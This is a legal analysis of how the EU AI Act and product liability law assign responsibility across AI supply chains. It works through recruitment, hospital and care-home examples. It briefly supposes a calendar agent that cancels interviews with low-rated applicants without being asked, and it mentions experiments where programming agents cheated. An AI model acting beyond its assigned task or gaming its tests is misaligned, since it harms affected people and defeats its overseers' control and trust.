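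Suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence do not need such an agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The employer would not need an agreement to use an open-source program that extracts text from CVs, but it would need one with the developer of a general-purpose model, even if it had only downloaded the model. The exception does not cover the finished system. Latham & Watkins' *Deciphering the EU AI Act* explains that a high-risk system remains subject to the Act even if it is open source.

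It is less clear how far up the supply chain the duty reaches. Schnurr (2026) examines this question in detail in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*. Suppose the employer is the provider of a system that combines the screener, the video module and the assistant, and each runs on a different lab's model. The employer would want information from the platform vendor, the maker of the video module and the three labs, but it probably has contracts with only the platform vendor and the lab behind its own assistant. Schnurr would have the employer make agreements with those two and leave the platform vendor to collect information from the rest of the chain.

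This is more practical than five separate agreements, but Article 25(4) covers only agreements with the provider of the high-risk system. If the video module's maker refuses to tell the platform vendor anything, the vendor has to rely on the contract between them.

Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. The operator of a search engine that an agent calls without such a contract would then have no duty. This would solve a real problem, because the operator may not know what the results are for, and the open-source exception does not cover a service merely because it is free to use. But a lab could escape the duty by selling its model only through a cloud company. The amended wording mentions models but not direct contracts, so it gives the proposal little support. Large suppliers would benefit from the limit,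 and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that gave support or input to the think tank behind the paper.

Even a supplier that clearly has the duty does not have to answer every request. In Schnurr's reading, the provider can ask only for what it needs to meet a specific obligation, and it can ask for more about parts that strongly affect the system's risks. The employer could reasonably ask the lab how accurately its model summarises interviews in different languages, but it probably could not demand the model's weights, which are a trade secret. The article's clause on trade secrets refers to paragraphs 2 and 3, although the duty to make agreements with suppliers is in paragraph 4. Recital 88 does cover trade secrets in those agreements.

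### Providers of models and providers of systems

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. The Act has no separate role for a fine-tuner or an integrator, so a company that does either job has to work out which of the Act's roles applies to it.

The lab that trained the assistant's language model has duties regardless of how the employer uses it. As the provider of a general-purpose model, the lab must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the lab must also evaluate and reduce that risk. The provider of the hiring system, not the lab, must study how recruiters use interview notes, even if the lab has complied with the rules for models.

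The provider of a system may lack full information about the model inside it. Schnurr's example is Microsoft's Copilot, which runs on OpenAI's GPT.

The two sets of duties also start at different times. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission has been able to enforce the model rules, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. The high-risk duties for recruitment systems start sixteen months later.

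The Act doesn't always give a duty to the company best able to fulfil it. For example, it requires the provider of a system, not of a model, to mark machine-made content. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) calls this an "odd quirk" and reports that system providers are asking model providers for marking tools. Advanced methods for marking plain text generally influence which words the model generates, so the employer, which is responsible for marking the assistant's notes, would probably need the lab's help.

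The employer could even become the provider of a model. Schnurr cites Commission guidelines under which a company that significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk may become the provider of the new version. Fine-tuning on a few thousand old interview notes would probably not change the model enough for that. If it did, the employer could not safely rely on the exemption for purely internal use, because that exemption does not apply when the use affects people's rights.

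### Three uses of a general-purpose system

Schnurr describes a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a CV filter on it. The filter sends the chat system a prepared prompt with a job description and a batch of CVs, and returns a ranked shortlist with a justification for each candidate. Schnurr concludes that the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the chat system a new purpose. This is the right result because the company chose the use, wrote the prompt and can test the rankings.

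How the filter is described still matters. If it is the old chat system with a new purpose, the chat system's provider can avoid the duty to help by ruling out high-risk uses in advance. If it is a new system with the chat system as a component, the rule on supplier agreements applies, which has no such opt-out. Schnurr asks the Commission to resolve this. Treating the filter as a new system seems more natural because the company wrote its own software around the chat system.

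However, the chat system may have been high-risk from the start if its provider marketed it for almost any use. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), the Commission's text effectively creates a presumption that such systems are high-risk. In that case, the rule on changed purposes would not apply, because it covers only systems that were not already high-risk. The company would still be the provider of the filter it developed, but the chat system's provider would have high-risk duties too.

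Another company in Schnurr's paper licenses the chat system as a general assistant for all its staff. Its recruiters screen and rank candidates themselves but use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some also use it to compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. The company never decided to buy or build a hiring tool, and Schnurr considers it unclear whether it has become a provider. He warns that a low threshold for becoming one would turn many deployers into providers. A university could face the same question if its teachers used the assistant to write sample solutions and then graded exams against them by hand.

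The answer may differ for summaries and comparisons. DLA Piper interprets the draft to mean that HR tools are more likely to be high-risk if they produce output about individuals and contribute to the substance of a decision about them. A systematic comparison of finalists does both. But a high-risk use makes the company a provider only if the company has changed the system's intended purpose. One recruiter trying a comparison once hardly does that. The case that the purpose has changed is much stronger if the company circulates a standard prompt for comparing candidates, or knowingly lets its recruiters make comparisons routinely. A company that doesn't want a provider's duties should prohibit comparisons and check that its recruiters comply.

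In Schnurr's most difficult case, the chat system's provider adds planning and outside tools, and a company connects the resulting agent to its internal systems. The agent may then contribute to a high-risk task that nobody assigned to it. For example, if a manager asks it to free up two hours on Thursday, it might evaluate job applicants unasked by canceling interviews with the three candidates it rates lowest.

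Schnurr finds the rule on changed purposes poorly suited to such agents. Read literally, the rule makes nobody the new provider, because it requires a person or company to have changed the purpose. The agent's original provider would have high-risk duties only if its presentation of the agent already covered such uses. Otherwise, the candidates lose their interviews because of a system that no company had to treat as high-risk. But once the company learns what happened, letting the agent continue looks much more like the company's own decision. The company could also have prevented the problem by not giving the calendar agent access to applicants' files.

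### The providers and deployers on the recruitment platform

appliedAI Institute's *The hidden first step of AI Act compliance* does not assign the legal roles on the platform. These are the likely answers:

| Part | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé screener | Platform vendor | Employer |
| Video module | Its maker, or the platform vendor if it sells the module under its own name | Employer |
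| Assistant | Employer | Employer |
| Language model under the assistant | The lab, as a model provider | None, because the role exists only for systems |
| Sentiment dashboard | Its maker, or the platform vendor if it sells the dashboard under its own name | Employer |
| Platform as the vendor sells it | Platform vendor | Employer |
| Screener, video module and assistant as one system | Probably the employer | Employer |

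The last provider in the table is the most debatable. The three modules share one high-risk classification under the draft rule on combined systems. The employer created this combination by connecting the assistant. The platform vendor did not supply it and may not know it exists. The vendor would be a stronger candidate if it advertised its plug-in connection for assistants that help assess applicants, because the combination would then be part of the purpose the vendor presented.

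The employer can be responsible for the combination without having to reconstruct the screener's training history. The vendor can remain the provider of the screener and supply the necessary information under a written agreement, while the employer concentrates on what it added, such as how its notes reuse the screener's scores. This division would be harder to defend if connecting the assistant counted as a substantial modification of the platform, because the employer would then replace the vendor as the provider of the modified system.

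### The complaint about upstream suppliers

BSA argues in its September 2026 paper that the draft guidelines would impose high-risk duties on the wrong companies. It objects that the developer of a low-risk system could become a "high-risk developer" because of what a customer builds, although the developer has no control over the customer. It wants the Commission to follow Article 25, which in its view makes the customer solely responsible. It adds that splitting responsibility would confuse regulators and users about who is accountable.

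The concern is reasonable. Suppose a small company sells a program that summarises any document, and a recruitment vendor uses it to summarise CVs for its ranking software. The small company knows nothing about the jobs, the applicants or the ranking, so it is badly placed to manage the risks of hiring.

But the draft does not clearly impose that duty. Paragraph 75 treats the combination as one system "for the purpose of high-risk classification" and does not identify its provider. The combined system can be high-risk even if its only provider is the recruitment vendor, which assembled it. In paragraph 14, the European Commission also reminds customers that they can become providers under Article 25.

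BSA has a better argument from paragraph 90, under which the component itself loses its exemption and counts as high-risk. A high-risk component needs a provider, and the obvious candidate is the company that sold it. However, under paragraphs 77 and 78, the classification depends on the purpose defined by the provider, who has to assess it before supplying the system. If the small company presented its program only as an office tool, a customer's later decision should not change that assessment. The recruitment vendor gave the program its hiring purpose, so the vendor should have the provider's duties. The small company would have a weaker case if it had advertised the program as a component for ranking applicants.

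BSA also overstates its case in calling the customer solely responsible. Under Article 25, the first provider no longer counts as the provider, but it must normally cooperate, and suppliers still need written agreements.

BSA's other objection is that the draft makes general-purpose systems high-risk unless the provider prevents every foreseeable high-risk use, which BSA considers technically impossible. Under the draft, however, the provider only has to set limits and describe them clearly and consistently in all its materials. BSA has a stronger case for asking the Commission to delete the sentence about uses that are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable", because the Act treats foreseeable misuse as outside the intended purpose and the sentence blurs that distinction.

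The Commission could settle most of the dispute by stating that whoever combines the components is the provider of the combination, and that a component's supplier is responsible only for the purpose it presented. Its planned guidelines on Article 25 would be a natural place to say this, but they had apparently not appeared by early December 2026. Until then, the employer and its suppliers can agree on who documents and tests each part, but an authority could still decide that a different company is the provider.

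## Deciding whether an updated system is still the same system

An agreement about who documents and tests each part can go out of date with the next update. If the platform vendor replaces the model inside the résumé screener, the existing documents no longer describe the screener in use. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" counts as a new system and needs a new conformity assessment.

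### What makes a change substantial

The definition is in Article 3(23), which the Commission's AI Act Service Desk reproduces. It covers changes to a system that is already on the market or in service. Such a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it has at least one of two effects:

- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, such as those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight.
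- It modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

A new model that shortlists fewer older applicants could meet the first condition even if the screener's purpose stays the same. An employer that starts using the screener to choose whom to promote could meet the second without changing the code.

Read literally, "affects" is broad enough to include improvements. The Act's explanation of the rule, reproduced in the European Commission's *Recital 128*, is broader still because it refers to changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system.

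The recital also links the concept to older EU product law, where the test is narrower. Schnurr sets out the three criteria in the Blue Guide, the Commission's 2022 handbook on product rules:

1. The change modifies the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the initial risk assessment did not foresee this.
2. The nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased.
3. Someone makes the product available or puts it into service.

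Under the second criterion, an update that only makes a product safer is not substantial. This is the better reading for AI systems too. Otherwise a vendor that removes a bias would face the same procedure as one that introduces it, and might put off the repair. The vendor still has to test the update to find out whether it removed a bias or introduced one.

The third criterion matters less under the AI Act. The provider must reassess a substantially modified system even if the current deployer keeps using it, according to *Article 43*, the European Commission's copy of the rules on conformity assessment. An employer therefore can't avoid the assessment by keeping its modified screener in-house.

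When a changed product needs a new assessment, the Blue Guide lets the manufacturer reuse tests and documents for aspects that the change does not affect. It also treats software updates as maintenance if they leave compliance unaffected. The Guide is not binding, but the Machinery Regulation will contain a similar definition from January 2027.

Providers of recruitment systems carry out the assessment themselves, so the platform vendor decides both whether its update is substantial and whether the updated screener passes. An authority can disagree, but probably only after recruiters have used the update for some time.

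If another company makes the substantial modification and the system remains high-risk, that company becomes the provider of the modified version. The first provider must then help the new one, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendments to the Act, added fines for failing to do so.

### Changes planned in advance

A provider can avoid repeated assessments by planning for changes at the start. Under Article 43(4), when a system continues to learn after release, changes to it and its performance are not substantial if the provider predetermined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Under Recital 128, the provider must also have assessed them at that point.

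A sentence such as "we may install a better model" would therefore be a weak plan, because nobody can assess a model that does not exist yet. A more useful plan would set limits on the results. Suppose the screener shortlists 32% of men and 30% of women, and the plan permits retraining as long as the lower rate stays at least 90% of the higher one. At the start the ratio is

30 / 32 = 0.94.

After retraining, the screener shortlists 33% of men and 24% of women, so the ratio is

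24 / 33 = 0.73.

The vendor planned the retraining but not this result, so the plan does not cover the update. It is less clear whether such limits would cover a completely new model, since the rule refers to changes the provider determined in advance, not only to acceptable outcomes.

Schnurr describes the breadth of the initial assessment as a strategic choice for the vendor. A broad assessment costs more at the start, but a narrow one leaves more of the assessment work to customers, who could become providers by making fairly ordinary adjustments.

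Agents make planning harder because they can change without an update, by accumulating memories or adjusting to feedback during use. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace how their behaviour drifts. This conclusion is strict, but a provider that cannot trace the drift cannot show that the changes stayed within the plan.

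### Five changes to a hiring tool

Schnurr describes a retailer that buys a screener assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level retail jobs. The retailer's personnel department then uses it to evaluate employees for promotion, feeding in performance reviews and attendance records and adding a feature that analyses video recordings. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate it. He also describes four smaller changes but leaves open whether they are substantial modifications.

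| Change | Who makes it | Is it substantial? |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion decisions, new data and video analysis | Retailer | Very likely |
| Use for every job the retailer advertises | Retailer | Probably, if the new jobs differ much from those assessed |
| Retraining on the last twelve months of applications | Retailer | No, if the vendor planned it and the results stay within the limits |
| New scoring weights and a lower cut-off | Retailer | No, if the vendor assessed that range of settings |
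| A newer underlying model, with a large effect on accuracy | Vendor | Probably, unless the initial assessment covered it |

Using the screener for every job keeps it within the same high-risk category, recruitment. But the screener's intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use, and a competency profile for shop assistants is of little use for judging who would make a good accountant.

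Routine retraining can change a system's behaviour even when the new data are of the same kind as the old. If recruiters recently began to favour applicants who live near the store, the retrained screener may learn that preference. The retailer does the retraining in this example, so it would become the provider if the results went far enough outside the vendor's plan.

The scoring weights are harder to classify because the retailer changes them through the vendor's settings page, without new code or training data, yet the ranking can change completely. The vendor chose which settings to offer, so it should assess the whole range. If it tested a weight of 10% to 30% for unbroken employment but lets customers choose 100%, a recruiter could make the retailer a provider by setting a weight outside the tested range. The vendor could prevent this by limiting the setting to the range it tested.

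Replacing the underlying model affects every ranking, and a model with better average accuracy can still be worse for one group. The vendor should at least run both versions on the same applications before switching. If the screener always calls the newest version of an outside lab's model, the model may change without a new decision by the vendor. The lab may not know the screener exists, so treating the lab as its provider would make little sense. The vendor accepted automatic updates, so it should either keep using a fixed version or plan for new ones.

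Small updates can also add up. If each of eight updates lowers the screener's accuracy for applicants with career gaps by one percentage point, no single update looks serious, but together they could reduce accuracy from 90% to 82%. Schnurr suggests that the Commission's AI Office consider periodic reviews of such series of updates, but acknowledges the extra burden. A less burdensome safeguard would be to compare every update with the version that passed the assessment rather than with the previous version.

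A vendor may want to try a new model on a small share of real applications first. Schnurr points out that the Act exempts testing before release but not testing in real-world conditions, so it is unclear whether such a trial counts as research or as use of a modified system. The distinction hardly matters to the applicants in the trial, because the new version helps decide whether they get an interview. The Act separately allows real-world tests of high-risk systems, but requires a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved.

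The grace period for systems already on the market ends when their design changes significantly. Under the July amendments, the grace period covers a "type and model" of system, so a vendor that sold its first screener in November 2027 could still sell identical copies in 2029 without meeting the high-risk duties. Recital 177 of the Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But the provider of an older system may never have done a conformity assessment, so there may be no plan or assessed version to compare the change with.

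Article 96 of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, but the Commission had apparently not published a draft by early December 2026. Schnurr recommends lists of changes that do and do not count, like those in EU guidance on medical software. He also points to draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, where the question is whether an update creates new ways to attack a product or makes known attacks more likely or more harmful. Bias and human oversight would need their own questions.

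### An update that affects four hospital systems

In the recruitment examples, someone changes the system whose results get worse. In Schnurr's hospital, an update to one system can make others worse although nobody has changed them. The hospital's clinical information system passes data between the four systems:

- **System A** estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications within 30 days of surgery. Physicians use the score to plan the operation.
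- **System B**, in the anaesthesia workstation, monitors vital signs and suggests how much anaesthetic to give. It is more cautious when A rates the patient as high-risk.
- **System C** monitors patients on the ward and alerts staff when they deteriorate. It uses tighter alert thresholds for patients whom A rated as high-risk and looser ones for the rest, to avoid exhausting staff with false alarms.
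- **System D** helps allocate beds and plan discharges, partly from C's estimate of how likely a patient is to deteriorate.

A's vendor then recalibrates its model on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes the score more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had declared this kind of change in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But B's and C's vendors validated their products with the old scores, so after the update both products may receive inputs outside the validated range.

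Suppose A classifies patients as high-risk if their estimated risk is at least 10%. The old version estimated a 78-year-old patient's risk at 12%, and the new version estimates it at 8%, which is closer to the truth. C alerts staff when a high-risk patient's heart rate exceeds 110 beats per minute, or when a low-risk patient's exceeds 130. When this patient's heart rate rises to 120 after the operation, C does not alert staff, though it would have before the update.

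A better score can therefore lead to worse care even though each system still works as its vendor designed it. C's vendor chose the looser threshold when the low-risk group contained few patients like this one. B might also have suggested a less cautious dose during surgery, and D might recommend discharging the patient too early if C underestimates the danger.

### Who should notice the effect

A's vendor knows about the update but may not know which other products use A's score. The vendors of B and C know which scores they used for validation but may not hear about the update. Only the hospital, which connected the systems, is sure to know about all the links, but it may not understand how a recalibration affects an alert threshold.

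The Act does not clearly require any of them to warn the others. Schnurr finds few rules in it on how companies in a supply chain should notify each other about modifications. Suppliers to a high-risk system need a written agreement with its provider, and the agreement could require notice of updates. That would help if B's vendor built its product specifically around A's score. But if the hospital connected the two systems itself, A's vendor may not count as a supplier to B at all.

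Article 72 also requires providers to monitor their systems after release and, where relevant, to analyse interactions with other AI systems. C's vendor might discover the missed alerts this way, but only after patients had been exposed to them. The Commission has to publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, and the guidance could require a warning before an update that changes the scores other systems receive.

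The work could be divided according to what each party knows. A's vendor would announce the update and describe how the scores change. The hospital would identify the systems that receive the scores and delay the update until the vendors of B and C had checked the effect. Those vendors could also state in their instructions which versions of A they had tested. An untested version would then fall outside the stated conditions of use, giving the hospital a clear reason to stop the update.

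The check has to compare the same patients under both versions. A check for invalid scores would miss the problem because 8% is a valid score. Monitoring the share of high-risk patients could also miss it if 60 patients left that group and 60 others joined. Running the records of 1,000 past patients through the old and new versions of A would reveal all 120 changes, and the vendors could then examine what B and C would have done for those patients.

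Counting the whole chain as one system would force someone to assess the combined risk, which four separate assessments can miss. But the combined system would need a provider, probably the hospital, which would then be responsible for software it can't inspect. A change to bed planning (D) could also reopen the assessment of the surgical risk score (A), even though no data flow from D to A.

It would be better to treat the chain as one system for testing updates but still count four separate providers. An update to A would require checks of B, C and D, an update to C would require a check of D, and an update to D would require no check of the other three. The safety link in Germany's test for assembled machines supports the same approach. An error in A can endanger a patient through C, but a fairly simple barrier is available. A can send the new score to physicians while still sending the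 old one to B and C until the vendors of B and C have finished testing.

The current law does not clearly require these checks. The definition refers to a change to "an AI system", and nobody changed B or C. The draft rule on combined systems does not fill this gap, because it only covers whether systems are high-risk, and these four already are. The guidelines on substantial modification would have to specify whether a change to a system's input can count as a change to the system. Who should compensate a patient harmed by a missed alert is a separate question.

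### When a modified model becomes a new model

General-purpose models need their own test because they have no assessed purpose to compare a change against. As Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes, the AI Act does not say which modifications create a new model or who is then responsible. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) are meant to fill this gap. They are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

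Whether an updated system is still the same system depends partly on who updates it. A model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run, and any later development by or for the same provider counts as part of the same model, even after release. If a lab trains its model further and gives it a new version number, the old and new versions may therefore still legally be one model.

Another company becomes a provider only if it changes the model significantly. The Commission's indicator for this is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Suppose the original took 6 × 10^24 operations. The threshold is

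6 × 10^24 / 3 = 2 × 10^24.

A recruitment vendor that fine-tunes the model with 10^23 operations uses less than 2% of the original training compute, far below the threshold. A company that uses 2.5 × 10^24 operations exceeds it. If the original lab had done the same training, there would still be only one model.

Companies that modify a model often do not know how much computing power the original lab used to train it. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes a fallback for companies that cannot be expected to know or estimate the figure. They use a third of 10^25 if the original model has systemic risk. Otherwise they use a third of 10^23, where 10^23 is the Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model.

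| What the modifier knows about the original | Threshold | Does a modification using 10^23 operations exceed it? |
|---|---|---|
| It took 6 × 10^24 operations | 2 × 10^24 | No |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | about 3.3 × 10^22 | Yes |
| Compute unknown, systemic risk | about 3.3 × 10^24 | No |

The fallback has odd results. If the original model has no systemic risk, not knowing its training figures lowers the threshold in this example by a factor of 60. The recruitment vendor would become a provider only because the lab kept those figures private, but would not become one if it did the same work on a more powerful model with systemic risk. A company planning a large modification should therefore ask for the figures, or try to estimate them, before it starts.

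CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that a company that becomes a provider by modifying a model has duties only for the modification. For example, it must add the new data sources and methods to the original documentation. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

### Changes that need no training

The threshold for models should not be used to decide whether a system has changed. Fine-tuning the screener on a few thousand past decisions may use a tiny fraction of the original compute and still teach it to reject applicants with career gaps. The underlying model would have no new provider, but the screener could be substantially modified. A lab's further training of its own model can also change a hiring system enough to require a new assessment, even though the law may still treat it as the same model.

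Some important changes use no training compute. A vendor could let the screener search applicants' social media, connect it to a new database, instruct it to prefer people who can start immediately, or remove a filter that blocks comments about applicants' health. Schnurr lists additional tools and data sources, revised instructions and altered safeguards among the changes that could affect a high-risk system's compliance. In Vaid's experiments with programming agents, a single sentence in the instructions appeared to make cheating much more common.

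The Commission acknowledges that training compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. It chose compute because developers can estimate it fairly easily and have only one number to check. Compute is a reasonable basis for sparing thousands of small modifiers from a model provider's duties, but it would be a poor way to tell whether a hiring tool still treats applicants as it did when it passed its assessment.

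The rule on substantial modification can cover new tools and instructions, but only for systems that are already high-risk. A general office assistant usually has no initial conformity assessment, so there is no assessed version to compare an updated one with. Its provider could add web search in March, access to personnel files in June and the ability to send emails in September without crossing the compute threshold. The Act would treat the assistant as high-risk only once its intended purpose included a high-risk use, such as evaluating job applicants. An employer that uses such an assistant should therefore review what the assistant can do whenever its tools or permissions change, even if the model stays the same.

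## Deciding whether a court faces one defective product or several

Product liability law makes the manufacturer of a defective product pay for certain harms even if nobody proves carelessness. When a compound system injures someone, a court has to identify the defective product. The court may find one product with several components, or several products that a customer connected, and this finding affects which companies the victim can sue.

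Suppose a care home licenses an AI assistant from the lab that trained the underlying language model, and adds a tool that programs the residents' medicine dispensers. The tool writes doses without a leading zero, so half a milligram appears as ".5 mg". The assistant reads this as 5 mg, and a dispenser releases ten times the prescribed dose. The lab could blame the tool's format, and the care home could blame the model for misreading the dose.

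### Products and components under the new EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985. It treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The directive does not treat information as a product, so an e-book that gives the wrong dose is not covered.

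A component is any item, tangible or not, that is "integrated into, or inter-connected with, a product". This includes a "related service", which is a digital service the product needs to perform one of its functions, such as the supply of traffic data to a navigation system. On its own, the definition is so wide that most devices on a network could be components of each other.

A manufacturer is liable for a defective component only if the component was within the manufacturer's control, meaning that the manufacturer connected or supplied it, or authorised or consented to someone else doing so. Presenting another company's component as part of the product counts as consent. Merely making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit a connection does not. In the directive's example, a company that advertises a television as including a video app is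 liable for defects in the app even if the buyer has to download it from another company's website.

This gives a fairly clear rule for a model with added tools. A tool counts as part of the lab's product if the lab supplied it, approved it or presented it as part of the assistant. If the lab only published an interface that any program can use, the tool is the care home's responsibility.

The lab could still be liable for the overdose, because its assistant is a product too. A court assessing a product's safety must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it. If the lab could expect customers to connect medical equipment, and such equipment often omits the leading zero, an assistant that misreads ".5" may be defective even though the lab did not control the tool.

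The care home may also be a manufacturer. The definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, which would cover a tool the home wrote itself. If the home had used a volunteer's open-source program, the volunteer would not be liable under the directive, but a company that builds such a program into a product it sells is liable for the program's defects.

### Start date and national laws

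The directive covers products that a company places on the market or puts into service from 9 December 2026. The start date was originally a day later, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it. Older products remain under the 1985 law, which left it uncertain whether stand-alone software was a product.

Unlike the AI Act, the directive needs national laws to take effect, and many countries are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted the following, less than four months before the deadline of 9 December:

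| Progress | Member states |
|---|---|
| National law complete | 3: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | 12, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands |
| First steps, no published draft | 7, including France, Ireland and Austria |
| No known public progress | 5: Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain |

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, passed the new law in early October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). But Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

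The delay matters because an injured person generally cannot directly invoke a directive against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows, but an old statute's wording may not cover cloud software. A resident of an Austrian care home could therefore have a weaker claim in January 2027 than a resident of a Hungarian one.

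Some differences will remain even after every country has a law. Reed Smith points to the development risk defence, which protects a manufacturer if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Finland excludes this defence and Germany mostly keeps it. If a lab's model failed in a way that no test available at the time could have revealed, the lab might have to pay in Finland but not in Germany.

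### Why a rejected applicant gets no help

The European Union's directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. Pure economic loss (lost money without any injury or damage to property), privacy infringements and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves.

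An applicant whom the résumé screener rejects because of a career gap loses a chance at a salary and may suffer discrimination. The directive compensates neither, even if the applicant can prove how the screener went wrong. It does cover medically certified depression, but an applicant who developed it would still have to show that the screener lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect. A court would probably hesitate to let such a claim get around the exclusion of discrimination. The applicant has better options under discrimination and data protection law, which the directive leaves intact.

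The same limit applies to agents that handle money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for lost money. JPMorgan, for example, makes customers bear the losses from its AI agent.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left and the case for trying again. In October, lawmakers were split over reviving the rules, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), so claimants shouldn't expect them soon.

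### The American rule for component suppliers

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. Many courts consult the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1998. It is influential but does not bind courts unless they adopt it. Under section 5, the supplier of a component is liable for harm from the finished product in either of two situations:

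- The component was defective in itself, and that defect caused the harm.
- The supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

The rule protects a company that sells a sound part and has no say in what others build with it. Faegre Drinker's *A Component Part Supplier’s Duty to Warn* explains that such a supplier generally has to warn only about the risks of the part itself, not those of the systems that contain it.

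The lab would therefore be liable for faults in its model, and for faults in the combination only if it helped design the combination. If the assistant had read the dose correctly and the tool had sent it to the wrong resident's dispenser, the lab would normally not be liable unless its engineers had helped the care home design the connection. Selling access and publishing a manual would probably not be enough to make it liable.

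This rule is harder to apply to a general-purpose model than to a switch or a valve. A valve has a pressure rating, so a court can check whether the valve met it. A model that misreads one number in a thousand may be good for drafting letters but dangerous for setting doses, so a court can hardly decide whether it is defective "in itself" without considering what the lab said it was suitable for.

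### Parts that a product requires

A manufacturer may have to warn about a part that it never supplied. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), the manufacturers had made pumps, turbines and other equipment for Navy ships. The equipment needed asbestos insulation or parts to work as intended, but the manufacturers often delivered it without asbestos, which the Navy added later. The families of two sailors who developed cancer sued the manufacturers for failing to warn of the danger of asbestos.

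Lower courts had taken three approaches. The broadest made a manufacturer liable if it could foresee the dangerous addition. The narrowest, known as the bare-metal defence, freed any manufacturer that had not supplied the asbestos itself. The Supreme Court chose a middle course, under which a manufacturer has a duty to warn if:

1. its product requires the added part
2. it knows, or has reason to know, that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use
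3. it has no reason to believe that users will realise the danger

A product "requires" a part if the manufacturer tells customers to add it, if the manufacturer originally included such a part and knows it will need a similar replacement, or if the product would be useless without it. The Products Liability Law Reporter emphasises that it is not enough for the manufacturer to foresee that the part will be added. The Court reasoned that the manufacturer usually knows more about the risks of the combination, and that a warning about them adds little to the warnings it must already give.

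The ruling let the families' claims continue, but it applies only to maritime law, so state courts can choose another rule for AI. The Federalist Society notes that the Court relied partly on maritime law's "special solicitude for the welfare of sailors", and that three dissenting justices preferred the bare-metal defence.

If courts followed this rule, the lab would have to warn about dangerous combinations with tools that its product needs. A chat assistant works without a medicine dispenser, so the lab might have no duty to warn about the care home's tool. An agent sold to manage medication would be useless without access to prescriptions and dispensers, so its maker should warn customers about ambiguous dose formats. The rule would often cover agents, because many of them can do little of what their makers advertise until the customer connects them to other systems.

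### Equipment that the first user adds

The U.S. Supreme Court drew a different boundary in *Saratoga Fishing Co. v. J. M. Martinac & Co.* (1997), a case about a fishing boat. American tort law generally doesn't compensate a buyer for damage a defective product does to itself, since the buyer can negotiate a warranty. It does compensate for damage to "other property". The boat's builder had installed a defective hydraulic system that another company designed. The first owner added equipment, including a skiff and a net, and later sold the boat. After it caught fire and sank, the second owner claimed compensation for the added equipment.

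The Court held that this equipment was other property, so the second owner could recover its value. The product was the boat itself, including the hydraulic system. Cozen O'Connor quotes a later court's summary of the test, under which the product is "whatever the manufacturer placed in the stream of commerce" by selling it to the first user.

A federal appeals court applied the same idea to a yacht in 2015. According to Willamette Law Online's *CHMM v. Freeman Marine Equip* (2015), the shipyard had built the bare ship, and the owner had arranged the interior separately. The interior was other property because the shipyard had no contractual responsibility for it. The timing of delivery was not the critical factor. The decision let the owner pursue its tort claims but did not decide whether they would succeed.

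For software, the lab's product would be what the lab supplied, including any parts it built in from other companies. The care home's tool would be other property. If a faulty model erased the tool's code, the home could try to recover the cost of the tool but not of the model, assuming the court accepted that code is property. The EU directive similarly excludes damage that a component does to a product if the product's manufacturer built the component in. It also excludes property used only for work, so the care home would get nothing for its tool under the directive.

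A tool can thus be separate from the product when the court calculates losses and still be something the manufacturer has to warn about. The two Supreme Court rulings are consistent because they concern different questions. A lab could not use the fishing boat case to argue that it has no duties regarding its customers' tools.

### Google as an alleged component maker

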